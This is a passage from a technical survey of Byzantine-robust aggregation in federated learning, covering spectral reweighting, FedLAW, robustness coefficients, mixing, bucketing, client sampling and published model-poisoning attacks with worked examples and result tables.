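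Whether the approximation is good enough depends on ε, the fraction of points that the cap allows the server to drop. Apart from statistical noise, the hidden objective rises by at least (1 − ε)/ε times the squared distance between the current weighted mean and the mean under a good weighting. The error from using the wrong gradient is at most about twice that squared distance. The steps therefore make progress if (1 − ε)/ε is greater than 2, that is, if ε is below one third. This condition holds at ε = 0.2, where the ratio is 4, but not at ε = 0.4, where it is 1.5.

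The one-third threshold also appears in a small example with two honest clients at 0, a corrupted client at M, and a cap of 1/2 on each client's weight. If the corrupted client has weight q, the variance is q(1 − q)M². When q is below 1/2, reducing the variance means reducing q. At q = 1/2 the slope is zero, so the search can get stuck there with an error of M/2. In general, f corrupted clients out of n can hold half the weight only if f/(n − f) ≥ 1/2, which means that at least a third of the clients are corrupted. Oliveira and colleagues cite a proof by Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt that stationary points can be arbitrarily far from optimal once the corrupted fraction reaches one third, and they observed the same threshold in their numerical experiments. The best weights still give a bounded error for corrupted fractions up to one half, so the one-third limit comes from the search.

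Their analysis covers four algorithms, three of them versions of *mirror descent*, a form of gradient descent in which the designer chooses how to measure distances between weightings. One version multiplies each weight by e^(−γs_i), where γ is the step size, and then restores the cap. Each step needs only one top eigenvector, which can be approximate if a slightly lower threshold is acceptable. For three of the algorithms, the guaranteed error from stopping early shrinks with the fourth root of the number of steps, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. The fourth measures the distance between weightings mainly by how far apart their means are. It needs only four times as many steps to halve the error, but must solve a quadratic program at each step. The error from stopping early also grows with the length of the longest update, so it makes sense for a server to discard absurdly long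 updates first.

The guarantee is less useful in small federations. It requires the server to allow for somewhat more outliers than it expects, including a margin of about ln(3/p) clients for a failure probability p, or about six clients when p = 1%. If four of 20 hospitals are corrupted, the server would have to allow for about 11, far above the limit of a third. If 10 of 100 clients are corrupted, it would have to allow for about 17, which is within the limit.

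### Does the error grow with the number of parameters?

Spectral weights are attractive mainly for how they behave in high dimensions. According to Cheng and colleagues, the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and naive outlier removal can guarantee only an error of order δ√d for d parameters, even with unlimited data.

The balance of pulls shows where √d comes from in the case of the geometric median. Take honest updates with independent noise of variance one in each coordinate, and suppose the colluders have moved the aggregate a distance D from the honest centre. Each honest update lies about √(d + D²) away, almost at right angles to the displacement, so on average only D/√(d + D²) of its unit pull points back. The forces balance when

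(1 − δ) · D/√(d + D²) = δ, which gives D = δ√d/√(1 − 2δ).

With a million parameters and 10% corruption, the displacement is about 112, while the standard deviation in any single direction is one.

With enough data, spectral methods remove this dependence on d. If we know only that the honest points' variance is at most σ² in every direction, Cheng and colleagues guarantee an error of order σ√δ. If the covariance is known and the tails are thin, the error is of order δ√ln(1/δ) standard deviations. At 10% corruption (δ = 0.1), these errors are 0.32σ and 0.15 standard deviations, ignoring constant factors.

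The difficulty in federated learning is getting enough data. The bounded-variance guarantee needs on the order of (d ln d)/δ points, or more than 100 million clients per round for a million parameters and 10% corruption. With far fewer clients than parameters, the honest updates are nearly perpendicular to one another, and λ_H is no longer about 1 but roughly d divided by the number of honest clients. The table uses this value of λ_H in the bound 2√(f/(n − 2f)) · √λ_H, again with a million parameters and 10% corruption. The geometric median's displacement is calculated for colluders far out in a random direction.

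| Clients in the round | Displacement of the geometric median | Upper bound for the best spectral weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 112 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 112 | 24 |
| 5,000 | 112 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 112 | 1.5 |

Spectral weights can therefore help a lot in a round with thousands of phones, but the gain with 100 clients is modest. The example also assumes that noise is equally strong in every direction. Oliveira and colleagues note that the true measure of dimension is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. If honest updates differ mainly in a few directions, this ratio is small however many parameters the model has, and a spectral method has less to gain. λ_H is also large when honest clients form two distinct groups, which lets attackers hide their updates along the line between the groups.

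### The cost for a large model

The covariance matrix of a million parameters has 10¹² entries and would take up four terabytes at four bytes each, but the server never has to build it. *Power iteration* finds the top eigenvector by starting from a random vector v and repeatedly replacing it with S(w)v, rescaled to length one. Each repetition requires one inner product per client and one weighted sum of the updates, so it takes about as much computation as two passes over the updates.

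When there are few clients, the server can do the heaviest computation once, because all the spectral quantities depend only on the inner products between updates. For 100 clients and a million parameters, computing the 100 × 100 table of inner products takes about five billion multiplications, and every later reweighting step uses only this table. With 5,000 clients, the table takes about 12.5 trillion multiplications, and the updates alone fill 20 gigabytes of memory.

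Secure aggregation is a bigger obstacle, because a server that sees only sums cannot compute inner products between individual updates. It could run power iteration through secure sums, but each repetition would need a new one, whereas the method of Pillutla and colleagues needs three per training round. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* brings high-dimensional estimators of this kind into federated learning and avoids the problem by grouping clients. The server sees only each group's average and applies the robust estimator to those averages. One corrupted client spoils its whole group's average, as it does when the geometric median is applied to batches.

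### Learning weights for the geometric median

The *auto-weighted geometric median* combines the geometric median with a search over weights. The server minimises

w_1‖z − x_1‖ + … + w_n‖z − x_n‖ + (γ/2)(w_1² + … + w_n²)

over the aggregate z and over non-negative weights that sum to one. With the weights fixed, this is the weighted geometric median problem, which Weiszfeld's algorithm solves. With z fixed, it is a convex quadratic problem in the weights, and the solution is w_i = max(0, (η − d_i)/γ), where d_i is client i's distance from z and η is the number that makes the weights sum to one. Clients further away than η get no weight. The server alternates between the two steps.

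Each step is convex, but the joint problem is not, because its objective multiplies weights by distances. For example, with two clients at 0 and 10 and γ = 1, the objective is 0.5 when all the weight and the aggregate are on either client, but 5.25 when the weights are equal and the aggregate is at 5. This last point is the midpoint of the other two, and a convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

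The penalty γ controls how many clients receive weight. In the four-corner example with an attacker at (100, 0.5), γ = 10 gives each corner a quarter of the weight and the attacker none, so the aggregate is the honest average. With γ = 1, putting all the weight on any single client gives the minimum objective value, 0.5, so the attacker's update is as good a solution as any honest corner. With γ above about 395, the penalty on unequal weights is strong enough to give the attacker some weight again. Capping each weight at 1/(n − f) would rule out the single-client solutions, which this objective allows because a weight can be as large as one.

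### FedLAW: weights learned during training

So far, the server has chosen weights by looking only at where the updates lie. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, also take into account how well the resulting model works. Their method, FedLAW, looks for model parameters θ and weights w that together minimise

w_1f_1(θ) + … + w_nf_n(θ),

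where f_i is the error, or loss, of the model on client i's data. The weights are capped and at most s of them may be non-zero. This second condition makes the set of weights non-convex, since mixing two weightings that drop different clients can give one that drops nobody. With s = n − f and a cap of 1/(n − f), the server can only drop f clients and weight the others equally, so FedLAW uses a slightly higher cap.

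For a fixed model, minimising this sum would favour the clients with the lowest losses, which may have easy data or report false losses. FedLAW instead chooses weights that make the losses low at the model those weights would produce. If g_i is client i's gradient and α the step size, the weights w would move the model from θ to θ − α(w_1g_1 + … + w_ng_n). A group of clients whose gradients agree can lower its own losses with a joint step, but including a client with a reversed gradient makes that step less effective for the others.

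One round takes two exchanges with the clients:

1. The server sends out the model, and each client returns its gradient g_i.
2. The server takes a tentative step with the current weights and sends out the result. Each client returns its loss f_i and a new gradient at the tentative model.

The server then computes a score for each client,

h_i = w_i + β(α g_i · ĝ − f_i),

where ĝ is the weighted average of the new gradients and β is a step size. It keeps the s highest scores, moves them to the nearest set of capped weights, and takes the real step with those. Despite the non-convex set, Parsa and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the nearest permitted weights exactly.

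The two parts of the score detect different attacks. A client that trained on mislabelled data tends to report a high loss. A client that has clean data but reverses its gradient reports a normal loss, and only the inner product g_i · ĝ reveals it. A simpler variant that used only the losses was slower to exclude such clients.

Clients report their own losses, so an attacker can understate its loss. Parsa and colleagues propose that the server discard suspiciously low losses and shorten overlong gradients. They tested an attack in which 40% of 200 clients sent reversed gradients with a little noise and claimed losses up to one standard deviation below the honest clients' average. The false losses raised the attackers' weights slightly in the first rounds and only mildly delayed their fall to zero. They did not test larger understatements, which the server relies on its check for suspiciously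 low losses to catch.

FedLAW also has a theoretical guarantee, which assumes that no corrupted gradient is longer than the longest honest one. The bound is loose. With 20 clients, four of them corrupted, one of its terms alone allows an error 5.8 times the typical distance of an honest gradient from its expected value. That distance grows with √d, so the bound lacks the dimension-free behaviour of the spectral methods.

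### How well do the learned weights work?

Parsa and colleagues trained image classifiers with 200 clients, of which 10% to 40% were corrupted. They divided the clients into ten groups, one per class, and sent each image to the group for its class with probability 0.6 or 0.9. The higher probability makes the data very uneven. The table shows percentage accuracy on MNIST in the hardest setting, with 40% corrupted clients and probability 0.9. The Bulyan rule selects updates close to one another and then combines them coordinate by coordinate.

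| Attack | FedLAW | Bulyan | Geometric median | Centred clipping | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 87.5 | 87.5 | 55.2 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Reversed gradients | 87.4 | 83.8 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Reversed gradients and random parameters | 87.5 | 85.5 | 57.2 | 10.0 | 68.3 |
| Small hidden shifts | 70.1 | 21.2 | 55.5 | 81.6 | 84.2 |

FedLAW is the best or level with the best in the first three rows. The results on CIFAR-10 are similar. Under reversed gradients, again in the hardest setting, FedLAW reached 59.4% accuracy and Bulyan 56.2%, while the plain average and the geometric median were no better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, FedLAW reached 38.0% and Bulyan 32.0% under the same attack, with 40% corruption and the milder unevenness.

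In the last row, however, all the corrupted clients send the honest average plus a small multiple of the honest standard deviation, and FedLAW does 14 points worse than no defence. On CIFAR-10 it also trails the plain average, by 28.3% to 33.0%. The cap may be part of the reason. With 40% of 200 clients corrupted, Parsa and colleagues set s to 120 and the cap to 1/110, so the 80 corrupted clients can hold up to 73% of the weight, compared with 40% in a plain average. The score is also higher for updates that agree with the group, and when data are this uneven, identical updates close to the honest average agree with it better than many honest updates do.

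The experiments set FedLAW's s using the true number of corrupted clients, which a real server would not know, although Krum and the trimmed mean also used this number. When it is unknown, Parsa and colleagues suggest starting with s = n and gradually lowering s. They also credit part of FedLAW's success to unequal weights among honest clients, which can make up for classes that became rare when the server dropped clients. But with 120 clients left and a cap of 1/110, a client's weight can be at most 9% above the equal share, so most of the benefit in these tests probably came from choosing which clients to drop.

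FedLAW detected most of the corrupted clients, but not all. Under reversed gradients in the hardest setting, it gave almost no weight to 90% of the 80 corrupted clients, so about eight kept some influence. When only 10% of clients were corrupted and they mixed two kinds of attack, it detected about 70% of them.

To limit communication, Parsa and colleagues update the weights only in the first 20 rounds and then keep them fixed, which adds 20 exchanges to a training run of 200 or 400 rounds. The weights had usually settled by then. Fixing the weights assumes that attacks start early, because a client that behaves well for 20 rounds and turns malicious in the 21st keeps its weight unless the server continues the second exchange.

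## How far from the honest average does the result stay, and does training still converge?

The guarantees so far depend on different quantities. The error scales with the largest distance from the centre to an honest update for the geometric median, with a threshold for the Huber aggregate, and with the largest variance in any direction for the spectral weights. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proposed a common measure, the *robustness coefficient* κ, which also limits how good the final model can be after a whole training run.

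A rule has coefficient κ if, for any n updates and any group S of n − f clients, its output z satisfies

‖z − h_S‖² ≤ κ · V_S,

where h_S is the mean of the group's updates and V_S is their variance. S stands for the honest clients. The server doesn't know who they are, so the inequality must hold for every possible group. In the four-corner example, a distant attacker on the horizontal moves the geometric median by 0.312. The square of that is 0.097 and the honest variance is 0.5, so with one corrupted client out of five, the geometric median's κ is at least 0.19. The known bounds on κ do not depend on the number of parameters, but the variance that κ multiplies usually grows with it.

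### The least error any rule can guarantee

Suppose that 16 of 20 clients send 0, the other four send 1, and the server knows only that four clients are corrupted. If the 16 are the honest ones, their variance is zero, so a rule with a finite κ must return 0. But the honest clients could instead be the four that sent 1 and 12 of those that sent 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their variance is 0.1875. The answer 0 has a squared error of 0.0625, which is a third of the variance, so κ is at least 1/3.

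With n − f clients at 0 and f at 1, the second group has mean f/(n − f) and variance f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². Dividing the squared mean by the variance gives

κ ≥ f/(n − 2f)

for every rule. If half or more of the clients are corrupted, the second group can consist entirely of clients that sent 1. The rule would then have to return 0 and 1 at once, so no finite κ exists. Attackers who stay within the honest spread exploit the same ambiguity.

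The error that Wang and colleagues describe as a weakness of the Huber loss matches this limit. They calculated a squared error of δV/(1 − 2δ) when all the attackers pull in one direction, and δ/(1 − 2δ) equals f/(n − 2f), so no rule can guarantee a smaller error in its own worst case.

### Do the known bounds tell us which rule is best?

Three other rules often appear in these comparisons:

- The *trimmed mean* drops the f highest and f lowest values in each coordinate and averages the rest.
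- *Krum* scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to the n − f nearest updates, itself included, and outputs the update with the lowest score. Because it ignores the f most distant updates, a remote decoy cannot help a colluder win.
- *MultiKrum* averages the m updates with the lowest scores. The table uses m = n − f.

Bareilles and colleagues define κ* as the smallest κ for which a rule satisfies the inequality. Proving the inequality for a given κ makes that κ an upper bound on κ*, and finding a counterexample makes it a lower bound. The bounds below are for 20 clients, four of them corrupted.

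| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| Huber | 0.33 | 4.00 |
| MultiKrum | 1.33 | 4.43 |
| Geometric median | 1.29 | 7.11 |
| Krum | 1.29 | 7.77 |

The upper bounds for the trimmed mean and the geometric median come from Allouah and colleagues, and those for Krum and MultiKrum from Bareilles and colleagues. The bound for the geometric median is 4((n − f)/(n − 2f))², and it also holds for the coordinate-wise median. The Huber bound comes from Wang and colleagues and assumes the server uses their ideal threshold, which in practice it can only estimate.

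The lower bound for Krum comes from an example in which nine clients send 1 and 11 send 0. Krum returns 0. If the honest group consists of the nine clients at 1 and seven of those at 0, its mean is 9/16, and the squared error is 9/7 ≈ 1.29 times the variance. The geometric median also returns 0 here, so it has the same lower bound.

The ranges in the last column overlap, so they don't rank the rules. The geometric median's κ* could be 1.29 and the trimmed mean's 2.67, or the geometric median's could be much larger than the trimmed mean's. Krum and MultiKrum can't be ranked either, although practitioners prefer MultiKrum and its upper bound is lower. Allouah and colleagues had described their analysis as tight, meaning that the bounds have the right order of magnitude. Bareilles and colleagues improved both of Krum's bounds, which showed that the constants were loose. They left the exact κ*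 of the geometric median, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median as open problems.

Comparing figures from different papers is riskier still, because they may bound different quantities. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) bounds the distance itself instead of its square, which gives the geometric median a coefficient of 2.67 in the setting of the table. The figure of 7.11 comes from the same proof, whose last step squares this coefficient, so the smaller number is not a stronger guarantee.

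A bound that is exact for one measure of error can also be loose for another. *RoPoLL* (2026), a paper on panels of language models that act as judges, gives an arrangement of updates in which the geometric median reaches the cone bound, (1 − δ)/√(1 − 2δ) times the radius of a ball around the honest updates, but the honest average is not at the centre of that ball. If the honest updates are placed symmetrically, the squared distance from the median to their average is only δ²/(1 − 2δ) times their variance, or 0.067 times the variance at 20% corruption.

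### The geometric median is biased even without an attack

The universal lower bound and the trimmed mean's upper bound both shrink to zero as the corrupted fraction does, but the geometric median's upper bound falls only to 4. This gap comes partly from a loose proof and partly from the geometric median's actual error.

Suppose all 20 clients are honest, 12 send 0 and eight send 1. The average is 0.4, but the geometric median is 0 because more than half the clients send 0. The squared error is 0.16 and the variance is 0.24, a ratio of 0.67. The ratio approaches 1 as the two groups approach equal size, but it can't exceed 1, because El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that the mean and the geometric median differ by at most the square root of the variance. Without corrupted clients, the true coefficient is therefore 1, a quarter of what the formula gives.

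Even without an attack, the eight clients have no influence on the aggregate. If they are hospitals that treat a group of patients whom the other 12 never see, the aggregate ignores the information about those patients. Allouah and colleagues prove that the coefficients of the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and Krum are all at least 1/3 if the server must allow for even one corrupted client, however many honest ones there are.

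Random noise can soften the effect in a large model. Suppose each update also carries noise of length s, perpendicular to the line between the two groups, and its direction varies between updates so that the noise cancels overall. The geometric median then lies at 0.09 for s = 0.1 and at 0.38 for s = 1, close to the average of 0.4. The median stays near the majority's position only when the clients within each group agree closely.

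### From one round to a whole training run

Training repeats the aggregation hundreds or thousands of times, so we need to know whether the errors build up. Allouah and colleagues analyse robust gradient descent, in which each honest client sends the exact gradient of its loss, the server aggregates the gradients with a robust rule, and the model takes a step in the opposite direction. Let F be the average loss of the honest clients and F* its lowest possible value. The theorem makes two assumptions. The gradient of F changes at a rate of at most L, and the variance of the honest gradients is at most G² for every model. After T rounds with step size 1/L, the server can pick a model at which

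‖∇F‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L(F(start) − F*)/T.

The second term vanishes as training goes on, but the first does not. F may be non-convex, as it is for neural networks, so a small gradient means that the model is close to a stationary point, where the loss is flat, but not necessarily to the best model.

The proof is short. Write g for the true honest gradient in a round and R for the aggregate. The assumption on L implies

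‖g‖² ≤ ‖R − g‖² + 2L × (the fall in F during the round).

By the definition of κ, the first term on the right is at most κG². Over all T rounds, F can fall by at most F(start) − F*. The average of ‖g‖² is therefore at most κG² + 2L(F(start) − F*)/T. The bound averages the errors over the rounds, so they don't accumulate. The server doesn't have access to g, so it picks the model whose aggregate has the smallest norm, which raises the constants to those in the theorem.

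If all honest clients have the same data, G is zero, and any rule with a finite κ reaches a stationary point despite the attackers. When their data differ, the guarantee can be weak. For 20 clients with four corrupted, ‖∇F‖² can stay as high as 28.4G² under the geometric median's bound and 10.7G² under the trimmed mean's. The assumption that a single G covers every model is also strong. For example, two honest clients with losses θ² and 2θ² have gradients 2θ and 4θ, and the gap between them grows without limit as θ does.

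Some error is unavoidable, whatever the algorithm. Let 16 of the 20 clients have the loss ½‖θ‖², which is lowest at 0, and let the other four have ½‖θ − a‖², which is lowest at a. If those four are corrupted, the right answer is 0. But four of the 16 might be corrupted instead and copying their neighbours, in which case the right answer is a/4. The server receives identical messages in both cases, so its answer is at least ‖a‖/8 away from one of the two. For these losses, that distance is also the length of the gradient. The honest gradients in the second case have variance 3‖a‖²/16, and setting this equal to G² gives an unavoidable ‖∇F‖² of G²/12. In general it is

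f/(n − 2f) · G²/4.

Neither more rounds nor a better rule can reduce this error. The trimmed mean guarantees an error of at most 10.7G², which is 128 times G²/12. Part of that gap comes from the convergence proof, because even for a rule with the lowest possible κ, 1/3, the theorem gives a bound of 1.33G², which is still well above G²/12.

### Mixing updates before aggregating them

The error in the theorem is κ times the variance of the honest updates, so a server can also try to reduce the variance. Allouah and colleagues do this with *nearest-neighbour mixing*. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, itself included, and then applies a robust rule to these averages.

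This works because any two groups of n − f clients have at least n − 2f members in common. An honest client's neighbourhood therefore differs from the honest group in at most f places, and a corrupted update can get in only if it is at least as close as some honest update that it displaces. The neighbourhood averages end up near the honest average. If a rule has coefficient κ, mixing first gives a coefficient of at most

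8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1),

which shrinks to zero with f, as the universal lower bound does.

In the four-corner example with the attacker at (100, 0.5), each corner's four nearest updates are the four corners. Mixing therefore changes all four honest updates to (0.5, 0.5), and the geometric median equals the honest average. An attacker at (1.2, 0.5) is among every corner's four nearest updates and still moves the result 0.26 from the honest average, compared with 0.31 without mixing.

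Mixing also restores some of the minority's influence. In the example with 12 clients at 0 and eight at 1, suppose the server allows for four corrupted clients. Each client at 0 then averages 12 zeros and four ones and gets 0.25, while each client at 1 gets 0.5. The geometric median moves from 0 to 0.25, so its distance from the average falls from 0.4 to 0.15.

Mixing improves the proven bound only when few clients are corrupted. With one corrupted client in 100, it lowers the geometric median's bound from 4.08 to 0.41, but with four in 20 it raises the bound from 7.11 to 16.2. Wang and colleagues note that mixing helps when the corrupted fraction δ is below κ/(8 + 9κ), where κ is the bound before mixing. For the geometric median's bound, this threshold is about 9%.

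The server also has to know f, which the geometric median alone does not require. If it sets f = 4 but five of 20 clients are corrupted, only 15 updates are honest, so every neighbourhood of 16 contains at least one corrupted update. If the corrupted updates are far enough away, they shift all the averages towards them. Five corrupted clients can then break the rule, while breaking the geometric median alone takes ten. Setting f = 9 restores the protection but reduces the benefit. In the example with 12 clients at 0, each of their neighbourhoods would consist of 11 zeros, and the result would be 0 again.

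Finding the neighbours requires the distance between every pair of updates, so the computation grows with the square of the number of clients. Secure aggregation makes this difficult, as it does for the spectral weights, because it hides individual updates from the server.

### Bucketing

*Bucketing*, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed in 2022, requires less computation. In each round, the server shuffles the clients at random, averages their updates in groups of s, and passes the group averages to a robust rule. This resembles the batching of Chen, Su and Xu, except that the groups change every round. Bucketing needs no distances between updates, and it is easier to combine with secure aggregation because the server needs only the sum of each group.

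Averaging in pairs roughly halves the honest variance on average over the shuffles, but Allouah and colleagues point out that an unlucky shuffle can group clients with identical updates, which leaves the variance unchanged. As with fixed batches, one corrupted client also corrupts its whole group's average. With 20 clients in pairs, four corrupted clients land in four different pairs in 69% of rounds, corrupting four of the ten group averages. The geometric median's proven coefficient is then 36, compared with 7.11 without pairing, and this increase outweighs the halved variance. Wang and colleagues note that pairing also reduces the breakdown point from one half to one quarter in the worst case.

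Allouah and colleagues tested both repairs on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them corrupted, and data that differed greatly between clients. The table shows each method's percentage accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks. Without corrupted clients, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone | After bucketing | After nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
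| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |

Mixing raised the worst result of every rule, although it worsens the proven bounds at 24% corruption. The first column gives another reason not to rank rules by their bounds, since the trimmed mean has the best bound but did much worse than the geometric median. Against attacks that use small hidden shifts, however, mixing lowered the geometric median's result from 92.0% to 81.3%.

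### What changes when clients train for several steps?

The convergence theorem assumes that each client computes one exact gradient per round. In federated learning, clients usually take several steps on random samples of their own data before uploading their results.

Pillutla and colleagues prove that RFA converges in this setting, but their proof covers only least-squares fits of models that are linear in their parameters. It also assumes that all clients draw their data from the same source and that the server computes the geometric median exactly. Under these assumptions, the error left from the starting point halves every round. The error from random noise stays constant if clients always take the same number of local steps, and vanishes if they double the number each round. After 20 doublings, a client would take about a million times as many steps as at the start.

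Zuo, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning With Adaptivity to Data Heterogeneity*, drop the assumptions of a least-squares problem and identical data. In their method, RAGA, each client averages the gradients from any number of local steps, and the server takes the geometric median of these averages, weighted by the amount of data. The loss may be non-convex, but the clients' gradients must have bounded length. If honest clients hold a share C of the data, with C above one half, the average squared gradient over the rounds approaches a level of at most

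(16C²H + 8C²σ² + 2ε²)/(2C − 1)²,

at a rate close to 1/T^(2/3). Here H limits the squared distance between one client's gradient and the overall gradient, σ² is the variance from random sampling, and ε is the error in computing the median.

At C = 0.8, the factor in front of H is 28.4, the same as 4κ for the geometric median with a fifth of the clients corrupted. With no attackers, C is 1 and the bound is still 16H + 8σ² + 2ε². A plain average would not have this remaining error, which comes from the geometric median's bias.

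Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, prove a bound in which extra local steps reduce the sampling noise, unlike in the bound for RAGA. With K local steps per round and a suitably small step size, the remaining error is of order κ(σ²/K + G²). The noise term σ² is divided by K because each update is roughly an average of K noisy gradients. In their experiments, raising K from 5 to 35 improved accuracy against the stronger attacks. Local steps do not reduce G², the differences between clients' data. The constants are very large, with 990κG² in place of the 4κG² for exact gradients, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the error scales than for estimating its size.

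Momentum also reduces noise. Each client sends a running average of its gradients from past rounds. This works well if the same clients take part every time, but a phone that the server selects only once or twice has few or no past gradients to average.

### A corrupted majority in a single round

Every guarantee above requires a majority of the clients in each round to be honest, and random selection does not ensure this. In the RFA example, where a quarter of the population is corrupted and each round draws ten clients, a round has an 8% chance of lacking an honest majority. Over 100 rounds, at least one such round is almost certain, and one is enough to break a geometric median. Federations of hospitals mostly avoid the problem because nearly every member takes part in every round.

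Larger samples make a corrupted majority rarer. In an example, Pillutla and colleagues calculate that when a quarter of devices are corrupted, RFA needs about 700 devices per round for a 99% chance of success over 3.3 million rounds. Few systems train for that long, but the number of devices needed depends only weakly on the number of rounds. For 1,000 rounds, the same formula gives about 460.

The 2024 paper by Allouah and colleagues gives a sharper condition. With a corrupted share δ, T rounds and an acceptable failure probability p, it is enough to sample about

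ln(4T/p)/D + 2

clients per round, where D = ½ ln(1/(2δ)) + ½ ln(1/(2(1 − δ))) measures how far δ is from one half. For a quarter corrupted, 1,000 rounds and p = 1%, this gives 92 clients. The condition covers only unlucky draws, whereas the one for RFA also allows for honest clients whose local training goes badly by chance. The paper also proves that no method with uniform random selection can manage with a much smaller sample, apart from a constant factor.

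When the server samples clients, the rule has to tolerate the worst round, so the error can be large even if corrupted clients are never a majority. In one of the paper's experiments, 15 of 150 clients were corrupted and the server sampled 26 per round for 500 rounds. The average sample contained 2.6 corrupted clients, but the server had to allow for 11 to be 99% sure of covering every round. No rule can have a κ below 0.125 with 15 corrupted clients in 150, or below 2.75 with 11 in 26, so sampling made this lower bound 22 times as high.

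Sampling more clients lowers this number, with diminishing returns. For 1,000 clients with 20% corrupted and 500 rounds, the formulas give a minimum of 57 clients per round for convergence and 186 for an error of the best possible order. Beyond that, a larger sample improves the guarantee by at most a constant factor. In a test on handwritten characters with 30 of 150 clients corrupted, training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round.

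## What can an attacker who knows the rule still do?

A bound on κ limits how far corrupted clients can move the aggregate, but an *adaptive attacker*, who knows the rule, can choose where to move it within that limit. Suppose the updates are gradients and h is the honest average. If the server takes a step of size α against the aggregate z, the honest clients' loss changes by about −α(h · z). An attacker who wants to ruin the model therefore looks for the reachable z that minimises h · z.

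The attacker's optimisation problem can be harder than the server's, because the reachable set of the geometric median need not be convex. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that one client's reachable set is convex with high probability, but only for large random populations. But an attacker doesn't need to find the exact optimum.

In the four-corner example, h is (0.5, 0.5), and a step of h would give h · h = 0.5. A lone attacker pulling directly against h moves the geometric median z to (0.211, 0.211), where h · z is 0.211, so training continues at less than half speed. If the model then improves until the honest square is centred on (0.2, 0.2), with the same spread, the attacker can still move the aggregate by the same amount, to (−0.089, −0.089). Here h · z is negative, so the step makes the model worse. The attacker can achieve this by sending (−0.089, −0.089) itself, which lies inside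 the honest square.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) pointed out in *Fall of Empires* that, for robust rules in general, a bound on the distance between z and h protects the direction of the step only while h is longer than that bound. For a rule with robustness coefficient κ, the step cannot reverse while ‖h‖² is greater than κ times the honest variance. As training approaches a good model, h shrinks towards zero, but the honest clients' noise and differences remain.

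### Why is an update inside the honest spread hard to discount?

The more parameters a model has, the further a malicious update can be from the honest average without standing out. If honest updates have independent noise of standard deviation σ in each of d parameters, each update lies about σ√d from the honest average, and any two lie about 1.41σ√d apart. If a fifth of the clients collude and shift every parameter by kσ from the honest average, with k below one, their updates are closer to that average than the honest ones are, but their deviations add up instead of cancelling.

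When a fifth of the clients are corrupted, the attack moves the mean by 0.2kσ in each parameter. It moves the geometric median by the full kσ, up to a limit of δσ/√(1 − 2δ), where δ is the fraction of corrupted clients. For δ = 0.2, the limit is 0.26σ.

| Shift sent by 20% of clients | Shift of the mean | Shift of the geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 0.05σ | 0.25σ |
| 1σ | 0.20σ | 0.26σ |
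| 1.5σ | 0.30σ | 0.26σ |
| 100σ | 20σ | 0.26σ |

The geometric median is far better than the mean against large shifts, but the mean is better against any shift below about 1.3σ. A shift of 0.25σ barely moves the mean, yet it moves the geometric median nearly as far as any larger shift could.

Tests based on distance cannot single out these colluders. At a shift of 0.25σ, each lies 1.03σ√d from a typical honest update, closer than the honest updates lie to one another. Spectral methods, which look for a direction with unusually high variance, can detect the colluders only when there are enough clients. The colluders add a variance of about 0.01σ²d along their common direction. With 100 clients, the honest noise has about as much variance in its strongest direction, but with 1,000 it has only a tenth as much, so the spectral methods can detect the colluders.

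### The attacks of 2019 to 2021

Experiments with several well-known attacks have demonstrated these weaknesses. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) shifted every parameter by up to 1.5 standard deviations. Their attacker saw only the corrupted clients' data and used it to estimate the mean and spread of the honest clients' updates, which is possible when all clients draw their data from the same source.

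On CIFAR-10, Baruch and colleagues corrupted a fifth of the clients and shifted the parameters by one standard deviation. Accuracy fell from 59.6% without an attack to roughly 43% with the plain average, 33% with a trimmed mean, 29% with Bulyan and 20% with Krum. Krum did worst because it outputs a single update, and it selected a poisoned one. With only 5% of clients corrupted, it still lost a third of its accuracy.

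Baruch and colleagues did not test the geometric median. By the calculation above, a shift of this size would move it slightly further than it would move the plain average. This fits the MNIST results of Parsa and colleagues, in which small hidden shifts hurt the geometric median far more than the plain average.

Xie and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the honest gradients. On CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, 12 corrupted clients defeated the coordinate-wise median and 11 defeated Krum by sending a negative multiple of the average honest gradient. The coordinate-wise median failed against long vectors. Krum ignored those but failed against short ones, which were close to one another and to the honest gradients. Krum's designers missed this weakness because they had tested it only against long vectors.

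These tests did not include the geometric median either, but a small example by Xie and colleagues applies to it, because the geometric median of single numbers is their ordinary median. Three honest gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 have a mean of 0.1. If two corrupted clients send −4 and −2, the median of all five is −0.1, which has the opposite sign to the honest mean.

In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) described an attacker who solves an optimisation problem in every round, trying to move the global model as far as possible against the direction in which honest training would have changed it. In their experiments, the attacker controlled 20 of 100 clients, and the data was spread moderately unevenly across the clients. The table shows the percentage of test images that a neural network got wrong, for handwritten digits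 (MNIST) and for tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer (CH-MNIST).

| Data and rule | No attack | Attacker sees only its own clients | Attacker sees all clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Krum | 11 | 75 | 77 |
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 6 | 14 | 23 |
| MNIST, coordinate-wise median | 6 | 28 | 32 |
| CH-MNIST, Krum | 29 | 73 | 81 |
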